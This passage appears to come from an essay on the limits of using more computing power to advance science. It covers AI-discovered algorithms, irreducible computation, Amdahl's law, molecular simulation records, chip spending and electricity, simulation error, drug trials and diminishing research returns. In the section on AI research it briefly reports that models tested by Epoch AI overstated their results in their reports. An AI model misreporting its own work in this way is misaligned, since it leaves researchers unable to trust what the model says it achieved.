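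Almost all the compute went into training the model. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but if each token takes a trillion operations, Leech and colleagues' upper estimate of 20 million tokens per result comes to 2 × 10^19 operations. LineShine could do that in about nine seconds at its Linpack speed. Training Grok 4 took 25 million times as many operations. This fits the claim well, because a company only has to train a model once and can then use it on thousands of problems.

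The amount of human help varied widely between results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI said people turned the arguments for the earlier ten results into manuscripts with the model's help (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Alpöge described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not said how much compute the disproof took or how much its researchers steered the model.

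People had also done much of the work before the AI started. They had stated the problems precisely and had often spent decades finding out which approaches fail. In many sciences, stating a question so that a computer can check the answer is a large part of the problem.

### Which results make larger problems solvable

Most of the new algorithms improve methods that were already fast. The table shows how many times fewer operations some of them would need, ignoring constant factors.

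| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of n points | n log n | n × √(log n) | 5.5 times for n = 1 billion |
| Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero | n^2 | n^1.962 | 2.2 times for n = 1 billion |
| Multiplying two n × n matrices | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | 5.3 times for n = 1 million |
| Shortest routes between all pairs of n places | n^3 | n^2.9994 | 0.8% for n = 1 million |

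Hardware improving at the Moore's law pace would provide a 5.5-fold gain in less than four years. Most of the new algorithms won't deliver even that gain in practice because they are "galactic", as Vitalik puts it, with constants so large that they are slower than the old methods at every size anyone will use. The proofs also show that little further improvement is possible in some cases. OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication, and about half of the textbook problems already had optimal algorithms before 2026.

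Another new algorithm finds the shortest network that connects a set of points, which is the first step of Christofides' method for the travelling salesman problem. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", to find a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the network. The best earlier method that made no random choices took longer by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it never exceeds four for any network a computer could store.

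Reducing a problem's running time from exponential to polynomial would matter much more, because it could turn a hopeless problem into a routine one. A few of the 2026 results come close to this or achieve it. Kalai lists the first algorithm guaranteed to run in polynomial time for games of chance in which both players see everything, but its running time grows with the number of positions, and backgammon has about 10^20 of them. Vitalik mentions an attack on lattice problems, which underlie some newer encryption systems. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but it requires a quantum computer.

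In October an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables, takes at least c^n steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant greater than 1. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly e^(n/√(log n)), which is only slightly less than exponential. The best earlier method took about 1.307^n steps. If we take the new running time literally, with natural logarithms, the new algorithm is faster only for problems with more than about 1.1 million variables. At that size, either method would take about 10^133,000 steps.

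The refutation matters more for what scientists can rule out. The argument that nobody can compare DNA sequences much faster than in n^2 operations rested on a stronger form of the same hypothesis, which the refutation also disproves. A much faster exact method may therefore exist, though nobody has found one yet.

Other results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are facts about mathematics that don't directly make any calculation faster. That proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime that always gives the right answer if the generalized version is true. The proof now guarantees that Miller's test is always right, but programmers already had fast tests that are almost never wrong.

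Huiberts similarly considers the practical relevance of the Hirsch conjecture's disproof limited, because real simplex programs don't follow the edges exactly. For example, they slightly change the limits of the problem, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version of the method with such changes runs in polynomial time. The disproof shows that these changes help. As for the strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of digits was seldom an obstacle, because ordinary programs store numbers to about 16 digits.

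Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, argues that complexity theorists have long been solving puzzles of their own making and forgetting the original practical problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for the October results but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas behind them. The experience of Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist and Aaronson's wife, is some evidence that people can understand them. She found OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture impossible to read without AI, but about a month later, after working through it with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she gave a three-hour public lecture on it.

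The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that compute can produce AI that finds new methods, but much weaker evidence that these methods will open up problems in other sciences. None is known to have sped up a molecular simulation or a weather forecast. But most are only weeks old, and OpenAI chose the problems for their mathematical importance.

### Research without a proof checker

AI has done worse in tests of AI research, where checking an idea means running an experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been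 exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

These small tests used models that have since been replaced, so they don't show that AI can't do such research, but they do suggest that success in mathematics doesn't carry over automatically. Lean rejects false proofs, whereas an exaggerated report looks much like an accurate one. The models in Epoch AI's test could measure whether a method worked, but each measurement took a training run. At one check a second, 5,000 attempts take under an hour and a half, but at six hours a check, they take more than three years on a single machine. Small, quick experiments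 would help, but they can miss a method whose advantage grows with scale.

### Processes that may have no shortcut

A search for better methods can also fail because no better method exists. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded a mathematical software company, argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that this is often the case. He treats every natural process as a computation. Scientists can use a formula to predict a planet's position centuries ahead without calculating every moment of its orbit. But Wolfram believes that most complicated processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that no person or AI can predict exactly what they will do with much less computation than the processes themselves take, so the only way to find out is to simulate every step.

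Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its neighbours. Some rules produce patterns that look random. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton, then asked it to continue patterns it hadn't seen. The network did well where the pattern was simple, but usually got the details wrong where it was complicated. Longer training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off.

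This is weak evidence about AI in general, because the network was tiny and had to guess the pattern in one go. A modern language model could write a program that runs the automaton, but that would support Wolfram's point, since the program would still have to go through all the steps.

Wolfram argues that every irreducible process also has "pockets of reducibility", features that people can predict with little work, and that AI may be good at finding them. In his view, science has mostly studied such features. But he also argues that new surprises will always remain, so AI will never completely "solve science".

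Mathematicians have proved a general version of this argument. Some cellular automata can simulate any computer, so the time hierarchy theorem applies to them, and no method can jump far ahead from every starting row. Proving that one particular process has no shortcut is much harder. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for a proof that calculating the nth cell in the central column of the rule 30 automaton takes at least about n steps.

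Lower bounds, which are proofs that a problem needs at least a certain amount of work, have long been weak for most practical problems. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports an advance on one such problem, deciding whether all the items in a list are different. For problems of this kind, the lower bounds for circuits like those in a computer chip had only ever grown in proportion to the input size, n. An OpenAI model proved a lower bound of n times a power of log n for this problem. It did so as a step in its work on matrix multiplication, and two outside mathematicians pointed out the proof's importance.

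In November Anthropic and OpenAI also proved a much stronger bound, for a quantity called the permanent. To compute the permanent of an n-by-n table, one takes every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplies the numbers in each choice and adds up the products. They proved that, for methods that use only addition and multiplication, the number of operations needed grows faster than any polynomial in n. Anthropic's bound is about e^(c × (ln n)^(4/3)), where c is an unknown constant. If c is 1, the number needed for n = 1 million could be anywhere between about 10^14 and the roughly 2^1,000,000 that the best known method takes.

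AI found faster methods for several problems that experts thought had none, including multiplication and 3SAT. Even the case for P ≠ NP is a matter of judgment. Aaronson lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the result on permanents. Failure to find a shortcut is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists, and no one has such a proof for protein folding or the weather.

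If a process has no shortcut, even a very capable AI must simulate it to predict it exactly. The motion of a folding protein may be such a process, but many biologists need only the final shape, which AlphaFold 2 predicts.

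## Limits set by chips, money, data and experiments

Even when the work needed to solve a problem grows slowly with its size, faster computers may not be enough. For example, doubling the period covered by a protein simulation only doubles the number of operations, but most of them depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra processors may not help. Extra processors also cost money and use electricity. And a program that runs correctly can still give a wrong answer if its equations or data are wrong.

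### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If that part takes a fraction s of the running time on one processor, then p processors give a speedup of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/p).

Suppose a program takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are serial work that can't be split. A hundred processors cut the other 95 hours to 57 minutes, so the program finishes about 17 times faster. A million processors cut them to a third of a second, but the 5 serial hours remain, so no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times faster.

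A program can get at least half of the possible speedup from LineShine's 13.8 million cores only if serial work takes up no more than about one part in 14 million of its single-core running time.

In 1988 John Gustafson replied that people usually buy a bigger machine to solve a bigger problem. If the serial work stays at 5 hours while the rest grows a hundredfold, a hundred processors finish in 100 hours what would take one processor 9,505 hours, a speedup of 95. Weather forecasting and lattice QCD benefit this way, because a finer grid adds work that many processors can share. But *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) explains that most molecular simulations can't grow like this, because they already include every atom and the molecules scientists want to study are limited in size.

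### Simulating a millisecond of molecular motion

With steps of about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), simulating a millisecond takes 10^12 steps in sequence. The simulation would run for about 12 days if each step took a microsecond to compute, and 32 years if each took a millisecond.

*LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) tested, on several supercomputers including Frontier and El Capitan, a standard program for simulating the motion of atoms. With two of the three force models tested, the program reached about 1,000 steps a second for any number of atoms, given enough processors. At that speed, a trillion steps would take about 32 years. With the third model, the program never exceeded 100 steps a second. The processors have to exchange atom positions at every step, and adding more processors doesn't make the messages travel faster.

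*Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) collects the fastest published simulations since 1964. The last column of the table shows how long 10^12 steps would take at each speed.

| Year | Machine | Atoms | Steps per second | Time for 10^12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | IBM 704 | 250 | 0.025 | 1.3 million years |
| 1995 | Paragon supercomputer | 500 | 400 | 79 years |
| 2017 | One graphics card | 512 | 35,400 | 11 months |
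| 2021 | Anton 3 | 24,000 | 980,000 | 12 days |
| 2024 | Cerebras wafer-scale chip | 200,000 | 1,144,000 | 10 days |

Until about 2005, the top simulation speed rose roughly tenfold per decade, along with processor clock speeds. On general-purpose machines it has hardly improved since 2010, although LineShine is about 200 times faster than the leading supercomputer of 2011. Most of the added compute went into simulating larger systems and calculating forces more accurately. A simulation of a trillion atoms ran in 2008, but simulations on general-purpose machines still typically cover less than a microsecond.

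D. E. Shaw Research designed Anton, the special-purpose machine that simulated the folding of twelve small proteins, to make each simulation step faster. In *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, Shaw, Dror and colleagues report a 1,031-microsecond simulation of the small protein BPTI. The previous record for a protein was 10 microseconds. *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023) notes that the first protein simulation, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds of BPTI, so Anton's was more than 100 million times as long.

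Anton's chips ran at only 485 MHz, much slower than ordinary processors. The machine was fast because it had circuits built solely to calculate forces between atoms, and because messages between chips took tens of nanoseconds rather than microseconds, as in ordinary clusters. By 2021, Anton 3 could simulate 100 microseconds of a million atoms' motion per day, according to *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021). That was over 100 times faster than any other supercomputer, and meant that simulating a millisecond took ten days.

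The hardware that provides this speed is less flexible. Perez and colleagues say the Anton machines had limited influence outside their own specialty because their hardware suits only certain force models. The Cerebras chip is programmable and holds 850,000 cores on a single piece of silicon, so messages between cores travel only short distances. Its record is for simple models of metals, and several of the paper's authors work for Cerebras.

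Few more such gains are possible. A machine a thousand times faster would have a nanosecond for each step, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time, the width of the silicon wafer from which Cerebras cuts its chip. Yet simulating a process that lasts one second takes 10^15 steps, or 32 years at a microsecond each.

Scientists can sometimes avoid long simulations if they only need an average, such as how often a protein has a certain shape. They can run thousands of short simulations at once, or push the molecule out of shapes it would otherwise hold for a long time. But Perez and colleagues warn that pushing the molecule distorts its natural motion, so this method can't directly show how a slow process unfolds.

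### Chips, spending and electricity

When a problem runs well in parallel, money becomes the limit. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, which is close to the pace of Moore's law. The estimate comes from only twelve quarters of data, and its range is 36% to 66%. At those rates, after ten years the same budget would buy 22 times as much compute at the low end and 159 times as much at the high end.

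In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. If spending stopped growing, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years at the present rate of chip improvement. At the recent growth rate of frontier training runs, it takes less than a year and a half.

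Fortune (2026) put the 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $724 billion. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is 106% more than in 2025, and TrendForce forecasts a further 60% rise in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to costlier components, so some of this money buys no extra compute.

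Companies will find it hard to keep raising spending this fast. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a forecast that capital spending will use nearly all the cash the largest cloud companies generate from their operations this year. They would have to fund further increases through borrowing, outside investors or much higher AI revenue. If spending by the nine companies grew 60% a year, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the current US economy.

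Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the trends in AI computing "appear set to continue through 2030". That is plausible for training, which is only part of the computing the companies buy. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run in 2026 would be followed by a $150 billion run in 2030, which companies spending trillions might be able to afford, and a run costing more than $22 trillion in 2034. Growth in the computing used for training therefore has to slow within about a decade, unless chips start to improve much faster or AI makes the world economy much larger.

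Electricity is a similar constraint. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the best chips do 40% more calculation per watt each year, though the estimate predates Nvidia's current generation. Training compute grows fivefold a year, and runs get about 1.4 times longer. The power a run draws must therefore grow about 2.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.4), or 3.6-fold once companies stop lengthening their runs. At the lower rate, a run that draws one gigawatt today would need about 40 gigawatts in four years, compared with average US consumption of roughly 480 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, and one that size takes about two years to build.

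### Errors that more compute leaves in place

A scientist with unlimited compute could still get a wrong answer. Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, use an engineering standard that splits the error of a simulation as follows:

total error = input error + model error + numerical error.

Input error comes from inexact starting conditions or material properties. Model error is the difference between reality and the exact solution of the model's equations. Numerical error arises because a computer solves those equations only approximately, for example on a grid. More compute directly reduces only numerical error.

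Suppose a predicted temperature is 2 degrees too high, and numerical error accounts for 1 of those degrees. With a typical scheme, 100 times the computation cuts the numerical error to a tenth, which lowers the total error to 1.1 degrees. Another hundredfold increase lowers it only to 1.01 degrees.

More compute can make a prediction worse. If a numerical error of −1 degree cancels a model error of +1 degree, a finer grid shrinks the numerical error, and the total error grows toward +1 degree. Adjusting a model to fit measurements can hide its faults in a similar way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that the adjusted parameters may absorb the model's errors and look more precise than the evidence justifies. Such a model can match past data well but fail under new conditions.

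To separate the errors, researchers can keep the equations fixed and refine the grid until the answer stops changing, which shows that little numerical error remains. They then compare the answer with an experiment. Uncertainty in the inputs and the experiment limits how small a model error this comparison can reveal. If the inputs make the result uncertain by 3% and the experiment is uncertain by 4%, the combined uncertainty is 5% (the square root of 3² + 4²), and a model error smaller than that is hard to detect.

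The errors are often difficult to tell apart in practice. Many simulations of turbulence compute the large eddies and use a formula for those too small for the grid, so refining the grid also changes the equations. Pereira and colleagues compare published results for the drag on a cylinder in a standard test. The results range from 0.6 to 1.8, and the more detailed types of simulation don't agree any better than the simpler ones. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, also notes that data may not be enough to separate the errors' contributions.

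More compute can reduce model error by letting scientists solve better equations that they already knew but lacked the computing power to use, as with thunderstorms in weather models. Molecular simulations can also use force models trained on quantum calculations. These models take much more compute than the older formulas but are more accurate.

Faster machines can also reveal errors that don't appear in short runs. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* names two traditional limits on molecular simulation, the length of the runs and the accuracy of the forces. When Anton extended the runs, Shaw and colleagues didn't know how accurate existing force models would remain over a millisecond. They expected long simulations to help test and improve the models, but this still requires laboratory measurements for comparison.

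A neural network that replaces the equations still has this problem. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) lists the same sources of error for learned models and adds that tests can only partly assess whether a model's structure matches reality.

### Drug development

In medicine, the slowest measurements are often trials in people. *Accelerators for Classical Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecules* (Jones, Allen and colleagues, 2022) reports that developing a drug takes nearly a decade on average and costs billions of dollars. Computers can help choose which molecules to test. Chemists can already order from catalogues of tens of billions of molecules, far too many to try in a laboratory, but a program can rank them by how well they are likely to bind to a protein.

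A drug that binds well to its target may still be harmful or useless in patients. Companies usually test it for safety in a small group, then look for signs that it works in a larger one, and finally compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of people. The last stage alone typically takes one to four years. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years, doctors have to follow patients for that long.

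Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them for trials and regulatory review. If computers made the other three years' work instantaneous, development would still take seven years, a speedup of only about 1.4 times.

Better predictions could help more by preventing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If the success rate rose from 10% to 20%, companies would test an average of five drugs for each success instead of ten, although each trial would take as long as before. But such predictions require good data on how drugs behave in people, and much of that data comes from earlier trials.

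### Diminishing returns across science

The physicist Claudius Gros thinks that diminishing returns affect established sciences in general. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, proposes that

progress ∝ resources^α,

where α is less than 1 and falls towards zero as problems become more complex. His main example is the German weather service. He measures forecast error as 1 minus the correlation between predicted and observed weather patterns. For forecasts one day ahead, this error halved about every 10 years. For seven days ahead, halving it took about 40.

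Gros assumes that computing power doubled every 18 months, which gives exponents of 0.15 for one-day forecasts and 0.0375 for seven-day ones. Halving the error therefore took about 100 times as much compute for one-day forecasts and about 100 million times as much for seven-day ones. These figures, like the regressions by Thompson and colleagues, include gains that came from better models and observations rather than from compute. Gros mentions those gains but doesn't estimate them.

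His second example is life expectancy, which rose in the leading country by a steady 2.4 years per decade for 170 years, while health spending rose roughly exponentially for at least the last fifty. Gros calls the obstacle in both cases a "complexity barrier", but says it isn't a hard one, since people can still make progress by spending more and more.

He concludes that funders should prefer many small projects to a few large ones. If results grow as the square root of money, one project with 100 units of funding produces 10 units of results, while four projects with 25 units each produce 20 in total. This assumes that results from separate projects add up, and often they don't. Four low-resolution weather forecasts don't add up to a high-resolution one, and researchers with only small computers would have seen little of the Transformer's advantage.

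*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by its number of researchers, and finds that it is falling sharply in many industries. In the case of Moore's law, doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, put the decline in the chip industry at 6.8% a year. At that rate, the number of researchers has to double every ten years to keep progress steady. The growth of computing power, which the claim treats as the driver of scientific progress, has therefore depended on a growing number of researchers.

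Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is a strange standard. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. There were 18 times as many researchers by then, so each added nearly two million times as much. The better measure depends on how people use the chips. For a problem that takes 2^n steps, each doubling adds one to the solvable size, so doublings are the right unit, and doublings per researcher have declined.

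One explanation for falling productivity is that scientists have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes this "burden of knowledge", which leads researchers to specialise, begin original work later and depend on larger teams. AI could ease this burden, because every copy of a model has the same broad knowledge. AI could also increase the number of researchers much faster than universities can. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers could grow that fast even if each still needed the same amount of compute.

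If AI multiplied the research effort on chips a thousandfold, physical limits would stop progress long before the growing difficulty of research did. Suppose every 25 doublings of chip density make the next one 18 times harder. The larger effort could then sustain at least today's pace for about 60 more doublings, but that would make chips 10^18 times denser, which is impossible with components made of atoms.

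AI researchers would also need to run experiments. A new way of making chips has to be tested in a factory, where a wafer can take around three months to go through all the steps. A thousand times as many researchers could plan many more trials, but they would need more factories to run them, and each result would still take months.
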